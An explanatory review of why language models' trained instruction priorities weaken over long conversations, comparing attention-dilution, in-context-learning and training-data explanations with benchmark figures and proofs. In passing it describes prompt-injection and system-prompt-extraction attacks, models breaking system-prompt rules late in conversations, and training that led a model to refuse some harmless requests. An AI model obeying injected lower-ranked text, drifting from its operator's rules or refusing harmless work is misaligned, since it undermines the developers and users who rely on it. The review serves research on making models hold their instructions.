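# Why trained instruction priorities weaken in long contexts: three competing explanations

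## What instruction priorities are and how their weakening is measured

Instruction priority is a language model's trained disposition to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The company that built or deployed the model usually ranks highest, followed by the user, then web pages, e-mails and other material that the model fetches with tools. Developers rely on this ranking whenever they write a rule that a user or a web page should not be able to override. The disposition weakens in long conversations. A model that follows a rule at the first question may break it at the thirtieth, even though nobody has withdrawn the rule and its text is still at the top of the conversation. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the weakening to how the network spreads its attention over a growing text, others to the behaviour shown in the conversation itself, and others to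 the shortage of long conversations in training.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces the next token: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the output of its tools. The system prompt is text the developer places at the start of the context to govern the whole conversation. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply.

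Companies build an assistant in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a network that continues text plausibly. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and a grader rewards the good ones. Both stages adjust the weights, the numbers inside the network, which stay fixed during a conversation.

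### How developers train the ranking

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the idea of teaching models to rank instructions by their source. They attributed a family of attacks to models often giving text from developers, users and strangers the same authority. In their example, an email assistant opens a message from Bob that contains an order to forward the entire inbox, and obeys it. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights. In their proposed ranking, system messages come first, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier replies, and tool outputs. A model that follows its last ten replies and neglects the system prompt therefore reverses this order.

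To train a model to follow the ranking, Wallace and colleagues sorted lower-ranked instructions by whether they fit the higher-ranked ones. For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, spread the pieces across the system and user messages, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For instructions that did not fit, they trained the model to answer as if they were absent, or to refuse if no sensible answer remained. This fine-tuning improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. It raised resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

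Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, state the rule exactly, for four ranks: system, developer, user, tool. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and $C_i$ the set that the $i$-th source, counting from the top, would accept. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if that intersection is not empty,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

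Each source of instructions may narrow the options left open by higher-ranked sources, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave no options. Order matters only between instructions of equal rank, where the later one takes precedence. The formula has no term for distance, so the rule gives a system prompt the same force at turn 500 as at turn 1.

Each IH-Challenge task pairs a high-ranked instruction that a short Python program can check, such as "Output must be valid JSON", with an empty slot for a lower-ranked one. A second model fills the slot with an attack, tries it on the model in training, and revises it. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that follow the high-ranked instruction. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the success rate of paid human attackers fell from 36.2% to 11.7% of their tasks.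 *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) instead describes a training set, Hiera-Suite, that pairs system and user messages that agree or conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels.

The better models now follow the ranking well in short exchanges. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, each with a single user message. Mean compliance was 84.6% when a user challenged the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool's output contained text meant to hijack the user's task. Models varied widely on user challenges, with GPT 5.4 scoring 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B scoring 60.4%. Long-conversation tests measure how adherence, the rate at which responses obey the higher-ranked instruction, changes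 when many turns separate the instruction from the reply.

### A rule in the context, a disposition in the weights

For example, a 200-token system prompt might have one firm rule, "answer only in French", and a user might then begin a long conversation in English. At first the assistant answers in French. Later it includes an English sentence in a reply, then writes a whole reply in English, and after that it may write only in English.

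Two things have to work for the model to keep writing in French. It must draw on the instruction in its context afresh for every token it produces, and its weights must hold a tendency, learned in post-training, to prioritize that instruction over lower-ranked text. Without the system prompt, even the best-trained model would have no instruction to write French. A model fresh from pretraining would treat the rule as just more text to continue. The puzzle is that neither the 200-token system prompt nor the weights have changed by turn 50, and only the text after the prompt has grown.

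An English reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to retrieve the rule or retrieved it but gave it too little weight. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports models that break constraints they can reproduce on demand, which is a reason to take underweighting seriously.

The user in this example also never asks for English. Hierarchy training centres on open conflicts, in which somebody tells the model to drop a rule, but here the pressure comes from the conversation as a whole. Many long-conversation tests also lack an open conflict, so they measure how well an instruction persists, and only indirectly whether it would override an explicit order from a lower-priority source.

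### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, made the first systematic measurement of the decline. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was the agent being tested. In one example, the agent's prompt was "Always reply in French", while the simulated user was instructed to always respond with lots of joy. The conversation ran for eight rounds, which this report calls turns.

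After the conversation has been recorded, the experimenters return to each round, replace the simulated user's message with a probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?"), and have the agent answer again. A short program scores the answer between 0 and 1. For the French rule, the score is a language detector's confidence that the text is French. Because the probe does not depend on the conversation, the rounds differ mainly in the history that precedes it.

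The benchmark has 100 system prompts in five groups: multiple-choice answers, characters to play, answer formats, facts to memorise, and languages. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, followed its system prompt less and less, and the decline was significant within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 declined less, but still by 10%. Attention is the weight the network gives each earlier token, and Li and colleagues also found that attention to the system prompt drops from turn to turn.

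In a side experiment, the experimenters gave the agent the other chatbot's probe question and found that it was gradually adopting the other chatbot's instruction. The agent had never seen that instruction. Its context held only its own system prompt and the two chatbots' messages, so it can only have picked up the behaviour from the way its partner wrote. The experimenters then repeated the main test with the partner's system prompt left blank, and took the result to rule out that prompt as the source of the drift. This control is only partial, because a chatbot without a prompt no longer writes joyfully but presumably still writes English to an agent that should be writing French.

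### VerIFY and the weight of past replies

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and Vanderbilt University, tests conversations of up to 50 turns with a benchmark named VerIFY. The benchmark has 28 instructions that a program can check, such as responding in bullet points, never using the letter "q", or never letting a certain password appear. In the standard set-up, the first user message contains the instruction. Ready-made filler turns follow, either trivia questions with answers or everyday dialogue. The last user message is a test question, and only the reply to it is scored. Half of the test questions are harmless and half are traps, such as a question about the colour of grass when the password is "green".

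The design is useful because the experimenters controlled the assistant's earlier replies. In one version every earlier reply obeys the instruction, in another every earlier reply breaks it, and in a third they left the replies unchanged. They also varied where the instruction appears. They tested four open models: Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 70B's final replies that complied, with the trivia filler.

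| Earlier replies | Where the instruction appears | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all obey | nowhere | 50.7 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| all obey | first message | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| all obey | every user message | 91.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| unaltered | nowhere | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| unaltered | first message | 62.5 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| unaltered | every user message | 74.6 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
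| all break it | nowhere | 17.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| all break it | first message | 58.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| all break it | every user message | 75.7 | 53.2 | 31.4 |

When the instruction appears only in the first message, compliance at 50 turns is 77.5% after a history of obedience and 16.1% after a history of violation. The two kinds of context average 4,745 and 4,865 tokens, so length cannot explain the gap. After a history of violation, repeating the instruction in every user message, including the last, raises compliance only to 31.4%.

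In the rows without any instruction, Llama 3 70B still complies with the missing rule 59.3% of the time after a history of obedient replies. Part of this compliance is accidental, because many answers happen to avoid a banned word. But hardly any answers open with "Indeed" by accident, and on the style instructions alone, compliance at 50 turns is 57.7% after obedient replies and 3.1% after unaltered ones.

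Between 10 and 50 turns, with the instruction in the first message, Gemma 2 27B lost 13.6 percentage points after obedient replies and 12.1 after disobedient ones. A history of disobedient replies lowered its scores throughout but did not make them fall faster. Llama 3 70B lost 5.7 points after obedient replies and 42.9 after disobedient ones, so conclusions about the effect of long conversations depend on which of these models is tested.

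The models also differ in how much a single violation affects their later compliance. In a further test, the experimenters planted one violating reply five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation and let the model write the replies in between. At 50 turns, Gemma 2 27B complied in 31.8% of cases, compared with 63.6% without the planted violation. Llama 3 70B barely changed, at 76.1% compared with its usual 77.5%. When the experimenters repeated the instruction after every violation they detected, Gemma's score rose to 76.4%.

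VerIFY is limited as evidence about system prompts because Robinette and colleagues tested none. The instruction and the test question both come from the user, so neither outranks the other. The unaltered replies can also serve as demonstrations, which are examples in the context of an assistant behaving in a certain way. If the rule is to begin every response with "Indeed", an ordinary reply that begins otherwise demonstrates disregard for the rule. The replies are therefore not neutral filler, meaning added text that lengthens the context but neither conflicts with the instruction nor demonstrates a behaviour.

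### Measurements on models of 2026

Newer models still follow instructions less accurately as conversations get longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models through 50-turn conversations with simulated users, and here the models wrote every reply themselves. The constraints came from real chat logs ("All responses must be snarky"). With a single constraint in the first message, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the outset, and by 63% when the user added them one after another. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven, lost at most 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated.

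When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even as late as turn 41. It then fell again, often faster than before. So a model can still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but it follows that instruction less reliably after many more turns.

The SEQUOR figures may partly reflect missing instructions rather than weakened priorities. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, SEQUOR used a sliding window that dropped the oldest text, which could have included the constraint. This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 27% in a mixed setting where every active constraint lay within the previous 15 turns. The scoring is also imperfect. A language model judged the answers, and in a check on answers with known verdicts, it wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant ones. That kind of error lowers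 scores at every turn, so it should not by itself make them decline as the conversation continues.

Larger models show the same kind of lapse. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.4 was given the rule "Never recommend any product priced above $50" at turn 9 and recommended $349 headphones at turn 17. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told at turn 8 to answer in numbered lists of exactly three items, was adding stray caveats by turn 14. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked first at remembering constraints across turns, which was Grok 4.5's weakest area. In one case, Grok had the relevant information but didn't apply it. It remembered that the user owned a cat and knew that lilies are toxic to cats, yet it recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats.

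### What grows along with the conversation

In an ordinary conversation, tokens, turns and demonstrations all increase together. Suppose the turns in the French example are as long as those in VerIFY's trivia filler, about 94 tokens each. After 10 turns, about 940 tokens follow the 200-token system prompt, which makes up 17.5% of the context. After 50 turns, about 4,700 tokens follow it, and its share falls to 4%. By then the user has also sent 50 messages in English, and each lapse by the assistant has left an English reply in the context as a demonstration for the next. A graph of adherence against the number of turns slopes downward whichever of these quantities causes the decline.

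McCauley and colleagues kept to one user message per test partly for this reason. In longer interactions, they argue, a change in score may come from harder tasks, a longer context or accumulated state, and have little to do with the conflict under study. Even deliberately changing one quantity tends to change others. At 50 turns, VerIFY's dialogue filler comes to 2,787 tokens and its trivia filler to 4,693. Llama 3 70B did better with the dialogue (60.7% against 49.3%, with unaltered replies), but length may not be the reason, because small talk and trivia answers also differ in subject and style. A cleaner experiment would paste a 4,000-token table of figures into a single user message of the French conversation, which would raise the token count without changing the number of turns or the number of English replies.

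Li and colleagues' paper includes all three explanations of the weakening in some form. They report the falling attention and the borrowed behaviour, and in their conclusion they blame a mismatch between single-round training and open-ended use.

According to the attention-dilution explanation, adherence falls because the system prompt's attention share shrinks as the context grows. Attention share is the fraction of a token's attention weight that goes to the system prompt. The French rule is still in the context, but it influences each new token less.

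In-context learning is a model's adaptation to patterns in its context without any change to its weights. According to the in-context-learning explanation, behaviour shown in the context acts like further training, so enough English replies outweigh what the model learned in post-training.

According to the training-data explanation, instruction priorities weaken because post-training contained few long, multi-turn examples of adherence to them. The model learned to prioritize the system prompt in short exchanges, but nothing in its training made it keep doing so at the fiftieth turn.

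## The attention-dilution explanation

According to the attention-dilution explanation, a model follows its system prompt less closely in a long context because later text draws attention away from it. Attention is the only operation in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that moves information from one position in the text to another. A system prompt can therefore affect a reply only through attention, either directly or by way of the tokens in between. The attention weights that a new token spreads over the context add up to 1, so any weight on later text leaves less for the system prompt. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering how strongly a model follows an instruction, treats the explanation as settled, citing earlier studies for the claim that instructions drift because attention to them decays with the length of the exchange. The arithmetic is not in dispute,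 but it is much less clear whether it accounts for the loss of adherence by turn 50.

### How softmax divides attention

A transformer represents every token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. From each token's vector, a head computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the head compares the latest token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ in the context. Each comparison yields a score,

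$$z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

The head's output is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so a token's key determines how much of its value vector goes into the output. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. A token that scores one unit higher than another gets $e \approx 2.7$ times its weight, and no token's weight is ever exactly zero.

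Now take a system prompt of $P$ tokens with $t$ later tokens after it, and suppose that every prompt token scores $m$ higher than every later token. The system prompt's attention share is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{P e^{m}}{P e^{m} + t}.$$

Real scores vary from token to token, but the formula stays exact if $e^m$ is defined as the average of $e^{z}$ over the prompt tokens divided by its average over the later tokens. The score margin $m$ can differ for each head and each new token.

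The formula gives the shares below for the 200-token prompt with the rule "answer only in French". At 94 tokens per turn, as in the example, the columns correspond to roughly 19, 211 and 2,126 turns.

| Score margin $m$ | 1,800 later tokens | 19,800 later tokens | 199,800 later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 45% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 86% | 36% | 5% |

With a margin of 4, each prompt token weighs as much as 55 later ones, and the French rule keeps most of the attention for the first 19 turns. But a fixed margin only postpones the decline. To hold the share at a constant level $s$, the margin has to be

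$$m = \ln\frac{t}{P} + \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

For a share of one half, the required margin is 2.2 at 1,800 later tokens, 4.6 at 19,800 and 6.9 at 199,800. It grows with the logarithm of $t$, so every tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3 units. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved the same requirement for a single target token among worst-case distractors.

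The score formula doesn't contain the context length, so the margin doesn't automatically grow with it. Training could make a network widen the margin in longer texts, but only up to a point. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the scores in every layer of a transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within fixed limits, so each token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Those limits can be very wide, though. At a margin of 15, a 200-token prompt would still hold half the attention when followed by 650 million tokens. The proof therefore shows that dilution sets in at some length, but not whether it matters at 5,000 tokens.

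### Scores that grow with the context

If fixed scores cause dilution, multiplying them by a factor that grows with $\log n$ should prevent it. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) tested this idea on small models. In a preliminary experiment, a model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed the logarithm of context length, consistent with the formula for a constant share.

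Scalable-Softmax multiplies every score by $s \log n$, where $s$ is now a learned number. The prompt's share becomes

$$\frac{P\, n^{sm}}{P\, n^{sm} + t}.$$

As the conversation grows, this share rises towards 100% if $sm$ is greater than 1 but still falls towards zero if $sm$ is less than 1. The method therefore protects only tokens that stand out from the rest by more than about $1/s$.

Nakanishi trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens and then asked them to find a seven-digit number hidden in much longer ones. The standard model failed beyond short contexts, but the Scalable-Softmax model still retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. Switching a model to Scalable-Softmax after pretraining recovered only part of the benefit. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax also helped with almost every position-encoding method it tested.

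Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) showed in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that under softmax, any added token lowers the attention weight of all the others. They replaced softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant text takes no weight from relevant text. A model using a version of this function whose sharpness adapts to sequence length was trained on 64-token sequences and reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task at 65,000 tokens.

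These results make it likely that dilution can make a model lose information when a text is far longer than the texts it was trained on. But dilution may not account for the whole gap, because Nakanishi also changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, and this change hurt the standard model even in short contexts. The results are weaker evidence about system prompts, since the tasks involved looking up facts and no model had a system prompt to follow or a conflicting instruction to resist.

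### Attention shares in actual conversations

Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt while LLaMA2-7B generated 12 conversations. They plotted this share for one of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the 11th in layer 24. It hardly changed within each reply but dropped sharply between one reply and the next.

Under uniform dilution ($m = 0$), every new token would lower the prompt's share, no matter who wrote it, and the fall would be steepest at the start. Suppose a 50-token question follows the French prompt and the model answers in 200 tokens. The share would drop from 80% to 44% during that first reply, but Li and colleagues found a plateau there. In the formula, either the model's own tokens add little to the denominator while it is writing them, or the margin falls when the user's next message arrives.

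Li and colleagues offer a geometric account of the staircase. Earlier research had found that a network's token vectors tend to lie within a narrow cone. A convex cone contains every sum of its vectors with positive coefficients, and attention outputs are such sums of value vectors. For a simplified transformer, they proved that if the system prompt's vectors lie near a low-dimensional cone, and the heads' matrices map that cone into itself, every token the model generates stays near the cone too. The user's tokens, which the model doesn't generate, can widen it. If those tokens pointed in random directions, the cone would very probably fill the $D$-dimensional space after slightly more than $4D$ tokens. Li and colleagues also showed that when text adds only some new dimensions, each one shrinks the original cone's portion of the volume by roughly a constant factor. They treat this portion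 as an analogue of the attention share.

The account has gaps. LLaMA2-chat-70B uses 8,192-dimensional vectors, but its context window holds only 4,096 tokens, so no conversation could contain enough vectors to fill the space. A stable cone also doesn't guarantee that the prompt's share of attention stays stable. If all tokens had the same key, their keys would lie on a single ray, a cone that never widens, but the prompt's share would still fall as $P/(P+t)$, the curve that the measurement rules out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the cones without tracking where the token vectors lie inside them.

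They also compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of attention, but that share still declined from turn to turn. This fits the idea that post-training raised the margin by a fixed amount, because the decline would then start from a higher level but still continue.

The staircase is at best suggestive evidence for the explanation. Li and colleagues measured attention in the 7B model but the main loss of adherence in LLaMA2-chat-70B, and they describe the finding as co-occurrence. The newer *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) reports that attention to any single earlier turn, averaged over layers, falls as a dialogue gets longer. This adds little evidence, because the average is almost bound to fall when a fixed total is divided among more turns.

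### Xiang's theorem

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the prompt's influence instead of its attention share. The question is how much of a prompt remains in the network's internal state after $t$ further tokens. (The title refers to black holes, which retain only a few properties of the matter that formed them.)

Xiang runs a model on two different prompts, each followed by the same text. The prompt offset $\delta_l(t)$ is the size of the difference between the two runs' vectors at layer $l$, $t$ tokens after the prompt. Because the later text is identical, only the prompt can cause a difference. For example, one prompt could be "answer only in French" and the other "answer only in German", with the same English conversation after both. An offset close to zero would mean that the network's state no longer reflects which rule the prompt contained.

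The theorem assumes that attention scores stay between fixed limits $-B$ and $B$. This follows from the architecture, which normalises vectors (rescales them to a standard length) before computing the scores. The theorem also assumes that the vectors are not too close to zero just before normalisation, because rescaling a tiny vector would greatly magnify small differences. Xiang checked the second condition on the sequences used in the experiments, and it held, though narrowly in one block of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

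Under these assumptions, a network with $L$ layers satisfies

$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L \, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t} = O\!\left(\frac{P\,(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}\right),$$

where $C_L$ depends on the network but not on $t$ or $P$.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time. With attention scores between $-B$ and $B$, no token can receive more than $e^{2B}/n$ of the attention in a context of $n$ tokens. For a token $i$ positions after the prompt, the prompt's $P$ tokens therefore receive at most $Pe^{2B}/(P+i)$ of the attention. The later tokens enter layer 1 with identical vectors in both runs, so their outputs can differ only through attending to the prompt. This direct path contributes at most a constant times $P/i$.

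From layer 2 onwards there is also a relay path, because a token can read other later tokens that have already absorbed something from the prompt. If their offsets are proportional to $P/j$ at distance $j$, the average over all distances up to $i$ is

$$\frac{P}{i}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1i\right) \approx \frac{P \ln i}{i}.$$

Relaying thus adds one logarithmic factor per layer, for a total of $L-1$. Since $t$ grows faster than any fixed power of $\log t$, the offset tends to zero.

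It follows that, given the text so far, the prompt's effect on the next token also tends to zero. The conversation can still carry traces of the prompt, though. A French rule leads to French replies, which make further French likely even if the network no longer uses the rule. Xiang tested this by letting models write freely from different prompts. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier given only a short stretch of recent text could tell which of two languages the prompt was in with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. It could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts switched language at some point. VerIFY found something similar when Llama 3 70B kept following a missing instruction after a history of obedient replies.

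### How fast the imprint fades

The bound is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured, so the measured rates of decay neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. The bound becomes useful only when $t$ is far greater than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token's query produces. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap is 17 to 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ greater than ten million. For a 200-token prompt, the bound would begin to matter only beyond two billion tokens.

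To measure them, Xiang used two families of small open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and 400 pairs of prompts. The pairs differed by one word, by a paraphrase, by translation into French, or completely. Passages from Wikipedia followed each pair. The offset shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with the following values of $\alpha$:

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
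|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, the trained models have decay exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. Pure dilution would give an exponent of 1, so a prompt ten times as far away would leave a tenth of the imprint. At an exponent of 0.6, it leaves about a quarter. The imprint still fades faster than in an untrained network of the same design. The exponent hardly depends on how different the prompts are. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, it was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for two that differed by one word.

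Xiang then split the offset into its direct and relay parts. In untrained Pythia-160m, the relay part barely decays, and beyond the first layer it makes up 73% to 97% of the squared offset late in the text. After roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training, the relay begins to leak, and the imprint fades faster from then on. By the end of training, the two parts shift the network's state in partly opposite directions, so neither part's decay rate explains that of the total, and Xiang considers only the sum reliable.

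Dilution does appear to drive this decay, which largely disappeared when Xiang boosted attention to the prompt. But this is limited evidence about instruction priority. Every trained model in the decay measurements was only pretrained, without the post-training that teaches a model to put system prompts first. The prompts were ordinary sentences unrelated to the Wikipedia passages. A network that predicts text well should make little use of an irrelevant opening sentence a thousand tokens later. A system prompt is supposed to stay relevant, and a post-trained model may preserve its influence much better. Xiang notes that training on dialogue could change the rate of decay. The texts were also short, at most 2,048 tokens.

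### Why attention weights are a poor proxy for influence

A head multiplies each token's weight by its value vector, so a heavily weighted token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the output. Such tokens are common. Attention sinks, for example, attract a lot of attention although they carry little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token of the text receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens.

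Sinks probably have a function. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that putting it on the first token keeps the network from blending its token vectors too much. If developers always begin the training texts with a special start marker, the model uses that marker as the sink. Otherwise the sink forms at whatever token comes first.

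An attention sink on the first token can hide a loss of attention to the instructions in the system prompt. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on the first token and 5% on the words of the French rule, and the experimenter counts both as system prompt. If the weight on the rule falls to 2%, the measured share falls only from 65% to 62%, even though the head has lost more than half of its attention to the rule.

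A small share of attention to the prompt can be just as misleading. An average of 1% across LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads could mean that every head gives the prompt about 1% of its attention, or that ten heads give it nearly all of theirs and the rest almost none. Information from the prompt can also arrive through the relay path, which this share doesn't count. In Pythia-160m, Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the decay of the offset only for a brief period early in training. Before that period, the measure didn't capture the relay, and afterwards sinks dominated the attention weights. The sinks formed after the decay had begun, so they did not start it.

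Attention weights can be useful evidence. In Nakanishi's retrieval test, the trials in which some head put a lot of weight on the hidden number were mostly the same ones in which the model found it. That test had a single known target far from the start of the text, so a sink at the first token could not distort the count. A system prompt usually sits at the start, where a sink can distort the measurement, and a falling attention share alone can't show that the French rule has lost its influence.

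### Sheer length or competition

The formula groups all later tokens together, but they can lower the prompt's share in two ways, either through their number or because a few of them match the query almost as well as the rule does. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) draws a related distinction between attention dilution, in which a growing amount of less relevant history surrounds useful information, and attention pollution, in which earlier errors or distracting content interfere with later replies. It treats both as separate from the position effect that Liu and colleagues found in retrieval experiments.

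Bansal and colleagues' mathematics shows how much a close competitor matters. If $c$ other tokens score no more than $\Delta$ below a target token, here an arbitrary gap, the target's weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + c\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

An important token, such as the word "French" in the system prompt, keeps 69% of the attention when there are ten thousand other tokens that each score 10 units lower. Its share falls below 3% when there are only a hundred other tokens but each scores just 1 unit lower. Most long texts will contain both kinds of token.

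Experiments rarely separate the effect of length from the effect of competition. Bansal and colleagues planted one bug in a code repository, or one error in a log of bank transactions, and varied the amount of surrounding material. Qwen3 models' accuracy fell sharply as the context grew. But the added code and transactions closely resembled the target, so length and competition increased together.

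Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, came closer to separating them. They kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background text. The average background token became less likely to outrank a token of the fact, but the fact still fell in the ranking and lost attention because there were so many more background tokens. For example, if 2% of 1,000 background tokens outrank a token of the fact, it has 20 tokens above it, and if 1% of 4,000 do, it has 40. The effect of this displacement on how many tokens a model needed to preserve its answer varied between models, and was weaker and less regular in the Qwen model they tested.

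Xiang's experiments suggest that training makes the content of the later text matter more to how long the prompt's imprint lasts. Shuffling that text's sentences changed the exponents of untrained Pythia-160m by no more than 0.01. In the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b, shuffling lowered the exponents by 0.09 to 0.18, so the imprint lasted longer in jumbled text than in coherent text. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deeper layers relevant information to use, which displaces the prompt, but did not test this.

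The two versions of the explanation make different predictions about the French rule. If length alone weakens adherence, the content of the added tokens, who wrote them and how many turns they fill shouldn't matter. With $m = 0$, pasting the 4,000-token table of figures after turn 10 would lower the prompt's share to 3.9%, as much as another 43 turns of chat would, and adherence should fall equally in both cases. A system prompt twice as long should keep the same share in a context twice as long.

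If competition for attention weakens the instruction, the table should have little effect, because columns of figures hardly match a query about which language to write in. A long English passage, or a short message about languages, could have a much larger effect. The results from Li and colleagues fit this version better, since the share of attention fell in steps when a user's message arrived, and not as the model wrote its own tokens.

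The benchmark results are also evidence that length alone doesn't explain the weakening. In VerIFY, Llama 3 70B complied far less after disobedient replies than after obedient ones, at almost equal length. In SEQUOR, a new constraint restored accuracy even at turn 41. If dilution were uniform, a constraint added at turn 41 would share attention with as many other tokens as one from turn 1, so the model should have followed it no better. Dilution can still explain this result if attention heads favour recent tokens, so that the margin shrinks with distance. The first layer of Pythia-160m does acquire this preference during training.

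Competition for attention is also consistent with the VerIFY result if the disobedient replies draw attention weight away from the instruction. Restoring that weight should then restore adherence, even with every disobedient reply still in the context. If the replies instead weaken adherence by showing the model how to behave, extra attention to the instruction would have to overcome their example.

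## The in-context-learning explanation

An English reply in the conversation takes up attention, but it is also an example of how the assistant writes. According to the in-context-learning explanation, its role as an example matters more, and its effect is like that of a small amount of further training. Some researchers take this comparison literally and have proved equations for it, but the equations either apply to networks much simpler than a language model or are too general to show how the context affects behaviour. A looser version, which treats demonstrations as evidence about how to continue, fits real models better and makes numerical predictions that experimenters can test.

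### A training step inside attention

Take a simple model that multiplies an input vector $x$ by a row of weights $W$ to predict a number. Training examples pair inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and the squared loss $\frac12\sum_i (y_i - Wx_i)^2$ measures how wrong the model is on them. Gradient descent changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from $W_0$, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step, the new prediction for an input $x$ is

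$$W_0 x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - W_0 x_i)(x_i \cdot x).$$

Each example adds its error, $y_i - W_0x_i$, multiplied by its similarity to the new input, $x_i \cdot x$. Attention without the softmax computes the same kind of sum, with each token's value multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the errors and the query is the new input, attention produces the prediction of a model that has taken a training step, even though no weights have changed.

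von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights that make a single layer of softmax-free attention do exactly this. They also trained such layers on random regression problems, and the trained layers ended up making almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. They expected the finding to explain only a limited part of how in-context learning works in transformers generally.

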